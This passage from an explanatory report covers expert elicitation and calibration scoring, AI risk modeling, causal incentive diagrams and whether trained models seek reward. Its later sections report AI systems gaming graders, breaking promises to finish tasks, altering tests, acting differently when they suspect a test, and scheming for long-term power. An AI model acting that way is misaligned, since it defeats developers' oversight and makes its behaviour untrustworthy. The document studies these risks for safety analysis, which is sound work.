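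They turn to numbers only after this, starting with the extremes. The interviewer asks the expert to imagine that the outcome fell outside them and explain how it happened, which often widens the range. For the values in between, the expert chooses between two bets with the same prize. One pays if, say, the well produces more than two million barrels, and the other pays if a spinner lands on the orange part of a disc. The interviewer changes the size of the orange part until the expert doesn't mind which bet to take. The orange share of the disc is then the expert's probability. In the last stage, the interviewer plots the answers as a curve and checks that the expert would bet according to it.

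Oakley and O'Hagan's SHELF protocol, which Novartis's asthma experts followed, adapts this to a group. The experts read a common dossier of evidence and practise on an unrelated question. Each then privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles, and a facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows the group all the curves. The experts discuss why they differ, then agree on one distribution by asking what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. They can do this without persuading each other, though a confident speaker can still sway the group.

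IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, keeps the discussion but doesn't require experts to agree. Each expert answers alone, sees the others' anonymous answers, discusses them with the group and answers alone again. The analyst then averages the second answers, usually with equal weights. Experts answer the four questions that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested, and the analyst stretches every range to a common level of confidence. For example, if an expert answers 10% at lowest, 50% at highest and 20% as a best guess, with 60% confidence, multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60 gives an 80% range of about 7% to 60%. This method is crude, but it lets experts use whatever level of confidence comes naturally. Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six more weeks for the elicitation.

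None of these protocols tests whether a particular expert is accurate. Reputation isn't a reliable guide either, since Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly.

### Scoring experts on seed questions

Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, tests experts by having them answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, along with the questions that matter. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that later becomes available. It should also come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, rule out almanac questions such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and scores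 on them don't predict how well experts perform in their own subject.

In an example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts on food poisoning estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that US inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for Salmonella. Each expert gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. The true number was 200. If an expert had said 60, 150 and 500, the true number would have fallen in the third bin, between the median and the 95th percentile.

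One answer says little about the expert, so the analyst counts bins over all the seed questions. A well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the answers in each outer bin and 45% in each inner one. The statistic

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

measures the mismatch, where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a bin and p is the share that should have. The expert's score is the probability that someone with perfect calibration would get a T at least this large by bad luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts with ten seed questions each.

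| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5th percentile to median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| T | | 3.6 | 17.3 |
| Score | | 0.31 | 0.0006 |

Expert A's ranges missed three of ten answers when they should have missed one, but A still gets a respectable score. Expert B's ranges missed five, all on the same side, and B's score is about 500 times lower.

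The analyst weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges. The information measure typically varies about threefold within a panel, while the calibration score varies by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

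In a study of invasive species in North America's Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 seed questions about such things as fish catches in 2006, before the official figures came out. Their scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two of the nine were given any weight in the combined estimates. A plain average of all nine experts had similar medians, but its ranges were about a third wider.

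Such results are common. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More than half scored below 0.005. The questions were about the experts' own subjects, so overprecision isn't just a product of trivia quizzes.

### Does weighting help?

The weighted combination nearly always beats a plain average when analysts score both on the same seed questions that set the weights. It did so in 44 of 45 cases in one early comparison, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that good scores on those questions may not carry over to new ones.

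Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the weighted combination on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting beat equal averaging in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues had by 2020.

The weighted combinations won because their ranges were much more informative, despite a lower average calibration score. On the held-out questions they scored 0.43, against 0.54 for equal averaging, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. That trade-off may suit someone planning a fishery, but in a safety case a range that wrongly excludes a disaster does more harm than one that is too wide.

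Robert Clemen, the decision analyst who worked with Fox, first tested whether the method would work on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, and weighting performed better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Cooke objects that this test is biased against weighting. In his example, two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, and it lands heads and tails equally often, so they deserve equal weight and their combined prediction is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's record look four times better than the second's. The reweighted prediction then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the test scores it on the removed tail. The objection is sound, and it's why later tests held out a larger share of the questions.

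*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a more basic complaint from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. They estimated that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the large public record of experts' scores. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

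The evidence supports Cooke's view that some experts perform better than others. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels almost never showed gaps between experts as large as the real ones. But all of this evidence comes from seed questions, so it shows only that experts who do well on some seed questions do well on others. We usually can't check whether they also do well on the questions that matter, because the answers to those aren't available.

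Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the score also assumes seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If fish catches were unusually low everywhere in 2006, an expert with sensible ranges would miss on every lake for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though that estimate depends on how the dependence is modeled.

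### Estimating the risks of AI misuse

AI risk researchers have begun to borrow these methods. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does if it succeeds. They wanted to know how these quantities would change as attackers got access to better AI. They measured the AI's ability by the hardest task it could solve on a standard test of hacking skill.

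Human experts estimated the quantities in one model, of ransomware attacks on small firms, in a two-round IDEA study. Nine of the 43 invited specialists took part. The model had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range, a confidence level and a written reason, and then go through them again after a discussion.

Some of the experts' answers showed signs of strain. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer at all five levels. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check measures consistency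 rather than accuracy, because all nine experts could be wrong together. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight attack models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five security experts of different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where a comparison with human estimates was possible, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two estimates that are each 70% lower makes the result about eleven times smaller. The humans' estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

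*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed such efforts. They thought useful estimates require people who know both a field of attack and how AI is developing, and that such people are rare. They also worried about missing scenarios. Models that cover only some routes to harm tend to give a lower bound on the risk, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound. Fischhoff's results with car owners suggest that experts who estimate the scenarios in front of them won't notice how much is missing.

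### Language models as the experts

Using language models as the experts would solve part of the problem, because they don't get tired. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play every role in an elicitation. Five simulated experts gave estimates with reasons, a simulated mediator summarised them anonymously, and the experts revised their answers.

To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' results. For the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents.

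The ranges were much worse than the best guesses. They contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so the panels were overprecise, as people tend to be. The simulated experts also agreed too readily. On one set of questions, those running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the mediator's summary and by only 0.5 after it. Those running on different models still differed by 4.4 points, so disagreement between models is a more reliable guide to uncertainty.

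The simulated experts also anchored. The briefing for the ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. When asked about the size of payments, four out of five simulated experts started from the product of these two figures, $165,000, and gave estimates that were far too low. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the written reasoning. They then reworded the question and ran it again, without the weeks needed to reconvene a human panel, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

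Cooke's weights can also be applied to a panel like this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that they gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and helped most when the pool contained unreliable models. When every model was strong, a simple average was competitive.

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between the best bots and professional forecasters, who had been clearly ahead in 2025. A large elicitation today would be hard to justify if it didn't include language models alongside people.

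Jackson and colleagues describe a circularity in using AI models to make forecasts about AI, since the forecaster is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. If developers train both on similar data, both may have the same blind spots. A capable model might also have an incentive to bias its estimate of how dangerous such models are, much like a project manager whose bonus depends on the next trial.

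### Too few answers to learn from

Checking human or machine forecasts requires known outcomes. The professionals and the bots could be compared because events settled every question within months. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm AI has already caused, which makes even models of cyberattacks hard to validate.

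Seed questions about incentives are even harder to write. A safety case might need the probability that a deployed system will interfere with its own monitoring if given the chance, and hardly any cases of that kind have been resolved.

Developers can write some calibration questions themselves. "In how many of these 500 programming tasks will the model alter the tests instead of fixing the program?" is clear, comes from the right field and has an answer that nobody knows until someone runs the tasks. But reviewers would have to accept that skill at predicting a model's behavior in a test carries over to predicting the behavior of a different, perhaps more capable, system in the world. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers who don't accept this will reject the weights based on experts' answers.

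Asking more questions of this kind would soon stop helping, because the answers would all depend on how that one model was trained. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is more informative than about 15 independent questions. A developer could therefore learn less about its experts from five hundred tasks on a single model than from a few tasks on each of twenty models that different companies had trained in different ways.

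## What does an incentive diagram establish about an AI system?

An analyst can sometimes prove from the arrows of a causal influence diagram alone that an AI system gains nothing by influencing a particular variable. The proof holds for any probabilities later added to the diagram. It can therefore replace expert estimates of how likely the system is to tamper with its monitoring, which almost nobody can check.

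### The machine's choice as a decision node

The diagram has the same parts as the driller's. The decision node is the AI system's choice, the value node is the objective its developers trained it on, and every arrow stands for cause and effect.

Decision analysts had already worked out what causation means in an influence diagram, but they required fewer of the arrows to be causal. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2016), a patient's genotype has no causal effect on a cure unless some decision, such as gene therapy, can change the genotype. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, also requires the arrows upstream of the decision to be causal, because it examines how a system's choice would change if, say, someone had given it a different instruction.

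An earlier version of their paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), combined the influence diagram with a structural causal model. In the combined model, each quantity except the decision is a fixed function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random term. A policy supplies the decision's function, which is a rule for turning what the system observes into a choice. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Once the policy is in place, the analyst can calculate what would have happened to any quantity if another had been different.

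D is the decision, U is the utility and X is the variable of interest. X(d) is the value X would have taken if the system had chosen d. U(X = x) is the utility that would have resulted if something outside the system had set X to x, and D(X = x) is the choice the system would then have made.

| Property of X | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | The system could do better if it saw X before choosing | max E[U] with X observed > max E[U] with X hidden |
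| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its choice in response to some change in X | for every optimal policy, D(X = x) ≠ D for some x in some circumstances |
| Value of control | The system could do better if it could also set X | max E[U] when the system sets X too > max E[U] |
| Instrumental control incentive | The system's choice affects its utility by way of X | for every optimal policy, E[U(X = X(d))] ≠ E[U] for some alternative d, given some possible observation |

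The last definition, the instrumental control incentive, is the hardest to picture. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest in *Incentives from a causal perspective* imagining two copies of the decision. One affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. X has an instrumental control incentive if changing the first copy alone would change the system's utility.

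The distinction between the two kinds of control came later than the diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used only the value of control, which it called an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues pointed out that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program had no way to make that happen.

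### Finding the arrows that matter

Some of the graphical tests depend on d-separation, a rule for deciding when one quantity can carry information about another. Information travels along paths in the graph, in either direction along an arrow, and what the observer already knows can open or block a path:

- In a chain, such as rain → wet road → accident, knowing the middle quantity blocks the path. Once you know the road is wet, hearing that it rained tells you nothing more about accidents.
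- In a fork, such as forecast ← weather → grass, knowing the middle quantity also blocks the path.
- In a collider, such as rain → wet grass ← sprinkler, the path is blocked until you know the middle quantity or something it affects. If the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely.

Two quantities are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise.

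Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, and watering affects the grass. He wants the grass to be green.

The newspaper is no use to Mr Jones. One path runs from newspaper to sprinkler to grass, but he knows his own choice, which blocks it. Another runs from newspaper to sprinkler, back to the forecast, back to the weather and on to the grass. The sprinkler is a collider on this path, so knowing his choice opens the path there, but knowing the forecast blocks it. The newspaper and the grass are d-separated, so the analyst deletes the arrow from newspaper to sprinkler. Without this step, a reader could infer from the arrows that Mr Jones could get greener grass by controlling newspaper deliveries.

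| Property of X | Graphical test | Passes on Mr Jones's lawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | X isn't downstream of D and, with an arrow from X to D drawn in, X is d-connected to U given D and the other observations | weather, forecast |
| Response incentive | A directed path runs from X to D after the deletions | weather, forecast |
| Value of control | A directed path runs from X to U after the deletions | weather, forecast, grass |
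| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path runs from D through X to U | grass |

A directed path follows the arrows forwards. For the value of information, U counts only the utility that the decision can affect. The weather passes the third test and fails the fourth because Mr Jones would like to control it but has no means of doing so.

A response incentive can be good or bad. Developers want a system to respond to an instruction to shut down, but they may not want it to respond to someone's race. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a system that predicts students' university grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school they attend, and school affects grades through education. Gender doesn't improve the prediction when the school is also an input, so the arrow from gender to the prediction can be removed. The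 path from race through school to the prediction remains, but withholding the school from the system removes that path.

### Cats, pandas and clicks

*Agent Incentives* describes a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows influence users' opinions, which in turn affect what they click, so opinions pass the test for an instrumental control incentive. Posts also affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others.

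A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* gives a numerical example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as one doesn't appeal to them. The user clicks on a cat post 50% of the time and on a first panda post 40% of the time. But reading about pandas makes the user like them, and they click on every panda post after that.

| Posts suggested | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions didn't change |
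| --- | --- | --- |
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Showing pandas gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, since a user who clicks once clicks five times. A system that maximises clicks will therefore show pandas. If it still showed pandas but the user had the opinions that five cat posts would have produced, it would get 0.66 clicks, which is the value of U(X = X(d)). Because this differs from 2, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

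The proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted from a fixed model of the user's original opinions. The value node then has arrows from the posts and the fixed model but none from the influenced opinions, so the path through those opinions is gone. The system now maximises the last column of the table and shows cats.

Carey later revised the remedy to reward the system for the clicks a user would have given after seeing inert posts, which change nobody's preferences. This allows for opinions that would have drifted anyway. But nobody can observe those clicks, so the developer has to infer them using further assumptions about how opinions change.

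Even the simpler version is hard to build, because a site usually learns about a user by pooling data from many users, whose opinions its earlier posts have already influenced. As the same commenter notes, learning from only one post per user would avoid this, but it would leave far less data and probably make the recommendations worse.

Armstrong and Gorman found a deeper problem, which is that the remedy can fail when two effects of a system's action always occur together in the data. In their example, a mobile game is designed to get a new player to buy an expensive mace that is no better than a cheaper sword. It matches the player against a stronger opponent who has a mace, and the player loses and concludes that the mace was the reason. Suppose the developer applies the remedy, so that the system predicts purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed. The player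 also learns how to fight with a mace during the match. Every player who learned this also changed their ranking, so the data can't show which of the two changes led to the purchase. If the system attributes the purchase to skill, it will still predict a sale and keep arranging the same matches.

The formal result still holds in this example, because the path to the reward now runs through skill and not the ranking. But the player has still been manipulated. The researchers behind the diagrams agreed that a system can influence a variable even when it has no control incentive on it, and said they had added "instrumental" to the name partly to make that clear. The critics thought this understated the danger, since the system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the ranking. The critics' point matters more for a safety case, because a claim about users has to cover what happens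 to them, whichever path leads to it.

### Soundness and completeness

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete for a single decision. Soundness means that if a variable fails the graphical test, no choice of functions and probabilities for that graph can create the incentive. Completeness means that if the variable passes, at least one such choice does create it.

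Both proofs for the instrumental control incentive are short. To prove soundness, suppose no directed path runs from D through X to U. Then either the decision doesn't affect X, so X(d) is the same as X, or X doesn't affect utility. Either way, replacing X with X(d) leaves utility unchanged.

To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let the system choose 0 or 1, let each node along the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the system still chose 1 but X took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, utility would be 0. The incentive therefore exists in this model.

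A missing path rules out the incentive in every model, while a path shows only that the incentive is possible. Suppose reading about pandas raised the user's later click rate on pandas from 40% to 41% instead of to 100%. Five panda posts would then bring 0.67 clicks, the system would show cats, and it would gain nothing from the user's taste for pandas (assuming that taste doesn't affect clicks on cats). The incentive would disappear even though the arrows stayed the same. Carey notes that researchers haven't established how often an incentive exists when the graph permits it, and that the tests don't measure its strength.

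The tests need no elicited probabilities, so they avoid overprecision and anchoring. Their conclusions depend entirely on the missing arrows, and a diagram with every possible arrow rules out almost no incentives. For the recommender, the conclusions depend on the claim that influenced opinions do not affect the reward.

That claim could fail if the company updates its model of users every night from the day's clicks, because today's posts would then change tomorrow's model and its predicted clicks. A system that maximises its total reward over a week would regain its incentive, even though a diagram of any single day would show no path. Oil companies took fifteen years to discover the false assumption in their bidding model, even though they had money at stake in every auction.

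*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* reports research showing that inferring incentives requires knowing the causal relationships in the environment. The arrows in an incentive diagram therefore have to be right even when we can observe the system, because records of its behaviour alone are often not enough to determine its incentives.

### What the analyst assumes

The proofs assume that one graph describes the situation whatever happens. Carey acknowledges that a tree of possible events sometimes describes it better. For example, an AI agent might be able to alter its log files only if it has already found a password. An analyst can still draw the arrow from the agent's actions to the log files, which is safe but lets the analyst rule out incentives for fewer variables.

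The definitions also concern optimal policies. Gender doesn't improve an optimal grade predictor that already has the school as an input, but a badly trained predictor might use gender anyway. Showing that a system has no incentive to do something is therefore weaker than showing that it won't do it. The experiments that compare trained models with these predictions are separate evidence.

The proof also depends on the developer's guess about what the system pursues. If the guess is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the developer's actual system.

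A less obvious choice is which part of the system to count as the agent. Carey's example is Q-learning, in which a system learns to score each action by the reward it leads to, then picks the action with the highest score. One diagram shows the whole system choosing an action, which affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward. The next state is on the path from the action to the reward, so it passes the test. Another diagram shows only the part that picks the highest score. Its value node is the score, and the next state isn't on any path to it, so the incentive disappears.

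The machine and its effects are identical in both diagrams. Any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it fails the single-agent test. A developer could therefore make an incentive disappear from the diagram by redrawing the agent's boundary. Reviewers should ask to see the alternative diagrams and give most weight to the one that rules out incentives on the fewest variables.

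### Side effects

A system can change something without gaining from the change. Suppose a user who has never read about pandas would click on panda posts 60% of the time. Under the fixed-model remedy, five panda posts have 1.38 predicted clicks, compared with 0.97 for cats. The system therefore shows the panda posts, which change the user's opinions even though the system gains nothing from the new opinions.

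Carey added a fifth property for such cases, the impact incentive. A variable X has one if every optimal policy moves X, on average, more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The graphical test is whether X and utility are both downstream of the decision. X does not need a path to utility, so this test rules out far fewer variables than the test for instrumental control.

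One countermeasure is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as X moves away from its baseline. But the penalty adds an arrow from X to utility, which creates an instrumental control incentive. The system now gains by holding the user's opinions in place. This could be useful if political content from other people were drawing users towards extremism, since the system would have an incentive to suppress that content. It would be unwelcome to a user who was discovering a new interest. The fixed-model remedy leaves opinions free to drift, so it would not hold that user back, but it offers no protection against harmful drift.

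### Several decisions

Most AI agents make many decisions in a row, and what one decision can achieve may depend on the others. In an example from Carey, a lock opens only when two dials both show 9. The system has an incentive to control the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because then nothing it does with the second will open the lock.

Ruling out an incentive is still straightforward. The analyst picks one decision, treats all the others as chance nodes and applies the single-decision test. If the variable fails the test, that decision creates no such incentive, whatever the system does at the other decisions. Passing the test is weaker evidence of an incentive than before, because a variable may pass only because the system chooses badly at the other decisions.

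When a diagram contains several decisions, researchers have a complete test for the value of information only if the agent remembers enough of what it saw earlier, a condition related to the no-forgetting rule. Carey made progress on the remaining cases but left the general problem open. This problem matters for AI agents with limited memory, since one decision might pass information to a later one in ways the analyst didn't anticipate.

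The models in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) can explicitly include the process that forms an agent's memories and the costs of that process. Standard models of acting on partial information instead assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. Benthall and Lujan's models can also limit which choices are available and include inputs that have no probabilities attached until another part of the model supplies them.

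Open inputs let an analyst build a large model from small ones. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Savings are the output of the first period's model and an input to the second's. The analyst works out what each level of savings would be worth in the second period, then uses those values to solve the first. Repeating a model of this kind with a discount on later rewards gives a structural causal decision process.

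Building from parts could make diagrams of complicated AI systems manageable, but checking each part separately isn't enough. One team might model how posts affect opinions, and another how opinions affect clicks. The full path from the decision (posts) through opinions to the reward (clicks) appears only when someone joins the two models.

### Several agents

Benthall and Lujan cover only one agent so far, but they credit Koller and Milch with an earlier extension that gives every agent its own decision and value nodes. The analyst then looks for an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its policy alone.

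Treating the other agents' policies as fixed would make the single-agent tests usable again, but it would repeat the mistake that the National Research Council's committee found in the bioterrorism assessment. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out, the properties involve hypothetical changes, such as letting an agent see something new, and other agents may adapt to those changes. An adversary who knows that you have better information may act more cautiously, so extra information can leave you worse off, whereas it never has negative value for a single decision maker who is free to ignore it.

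### AI systems as employees

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) starts from economics instead. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may want something else. The principal can be a person or another AI system that hands out subtasks. Economists call the resulting shortfall agency loss. A typical cause is a bonus like the drug company manager's, which depends on starting phase 3.

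The agent may hide what it does or what it is. Economists call hidden action moral hazard, and Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three, and a poor result brings in $500. The employer can't see how hard the miner works, so a miner on a fixed wage has no reason to make the effort. If the effort costs the miner the equivalent of $30, a $90 bonus for a good find covers it, since (2/3 − 1/3) × 90 = 30. The employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to $1,440 after the bonus.

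Hidden information about the agent itself leads to adverse selection. Suppose one in ten candidate models has aims its developer would reject, and those models behave well whenever they suspect a test. If they pass every test that the other models pass, a model that passes still has a one in ten chance of having such aims. The developer needs a test that a model with bad aims would have to give up something it wants to pass. Rauba and colleagues argue that scheming fits these two categories, and that it is a rational response when goals conflict, monitoring is imperfect and the system knows about the monitoring.

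The single-agent diagrams leave most of this out. They have no node for the developer's choice of what to monitor, and they take the agent's objective as given, although the agent may be hiding it. The economic approach is also used to choose rules and rewards that lead to better behaviour, whereas a diagram is mainly used to check a design that someone has already proposed. A multi-agent diagram could represent much of the problem, with a chance node for the agent's aims that only the agent observes and no arrow from its actions to the developer's decision. The analyst would then need probabilities for those aims, as in adversarial risk analysis.

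Rauba and colleagues argue for a research programme but offer no equivalent of the graphical proofs, and they leave open what a contract with a language model would be. They defend treating language models as rational because developers train them to optimise objective functions, but this is in tension with their evidence of conflicting goals, which comes from models that appear to have acquired goals nobody gave them. If a model maximises its training objective, the developer knows what belongs in the value node. Otherwise the developer, unlike the owner of a gold mine, has to design a reward for an agent without knowing what it wants.

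## Do trained models behave as incentive diagrams predict?

An incentive diagram describes what an optimal agent would do, whereas training produces a policy that scored well on the cases it was trained on. The policy can behave differently from what the diagram predicts because it fails to find the best action, or because it has become good at pursuing a different goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example of the second problem. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, which also reached the coin during training. A diagram with "coin" in the value node would have predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly until someone moved the coin.

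### Is reward what the model is after?

Modelers usually choose the reward the developer used in training as the value node. Alex Turner questioned this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. An agent trained to find pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably gave up the pizza for the reward signal. Turner argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its actions, won't generally produce such systems.

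In his argument, the training algorithm scores the results of the model's actions and strengthens whatever computations led to well-scored ones. If a model picks up litter when it sees some, and the action scores well, the model becomes more likely to do it again. This process doesn't require the model to have a concept of reward.

Training can also miss the best-paid action. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.8. For a model choosing between the two, the simplest form of this training pushes it towards cheating with an average strength proportional to

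p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.8),

where p is the current probability that it cheats. If p is 0.5, the push is 0.05. If p is one in a million, the push is 250,000 times weaker, so the model may finish training without ever having cheated. An incentive diagram can't represent this difference, because an optimal agent cheats in both cases.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions the model has tried. A system such as AlphaZero, which searches ahead for valuable moves, needs a separate analysis. The argument also does not rule out that a model could come to aim at reward. Language models can learn what a grader is (the automated process that scores their outputs), and figuring out what the grader scores highly is a useful strategy in almost every training environment.

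A model might cheat from habit, so evidence of cheating alone can't settle this question. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

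| Point in the training of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers used documents because a capable model may take a preference stated in its prompt to be a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one of their examples and chose what it thought the evaluator wanted to see.

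They found a similar trend in coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by evaluation. Its sensitivity to disagreements between other authorities changed much less. These checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the public version of o3.

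This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make beliefs about reward drive a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. A model that pleased graders to avoid modification would behave the same way, and Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking. On this task, "reward" was a reasonable guess for the late checkpoint's value node, but it would have explained much less of the early checkpoint's behaviour.

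### Four aims that fit the same training record

If reward isn't the only candidate for the value node, a developer needs a way to list the others. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose one in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a motivation as a pattern inside the model that gains or loses influence during training. Training favours a motivation to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes the motivation to keep its influence.

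A causal graph can show how training selects a coding agent's motivations. The agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and what score a reward model gives it. These determine its reward, and the reward determines which motivations still have influence when the developer deploys the model. That influence then has further effects. A motivation can do well under selection if its goal is one of the causes of that influence, such as a high score, or one of its effects.

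| What the model pursues | Why training might favour it | Likely behaviour in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, or continued influence | Getting it leads directly to selection | Follows whatever selection pressures it still finds |
| A long-term goal that requires influence ("scheming") | Good behaviour in training preserves the influence | Seeks long-term power |
| A patchwork of narrower aims | Each aim goes with high reward in some setting | Depends on the aims, and may resemble training |
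| What the developer intended | The reward matches the intention, where it does | As intended |

Mallen and Shlegeris discuss an experiment that could separate some of these motivations. In an "honest test", a developer credibly offers the model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants influence in deployment should refuse, because accepting would prompt the developer to retrain it. A model with the intended aims should also refuse, so a refusal doesn't distinguish this best case from the worst case, a model that wants influence.

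In the proposed model, the motivation an AI ends up with depends on how likely that motivation was to arise before training rewarded it, as well as on how well it is rewarded. A motivation can be more likely to arise because it is simpler, for instance, or because the AI learned it from human writing. Suppose the intended motivation starts out 90 times as likely as reward-seeking, and training increases the relative odds of reward-seeking tenfold. The intended motivation is then still nine times as likely, whereas an analysis that assumed perfect optimisation would have predicted reward-seeking.

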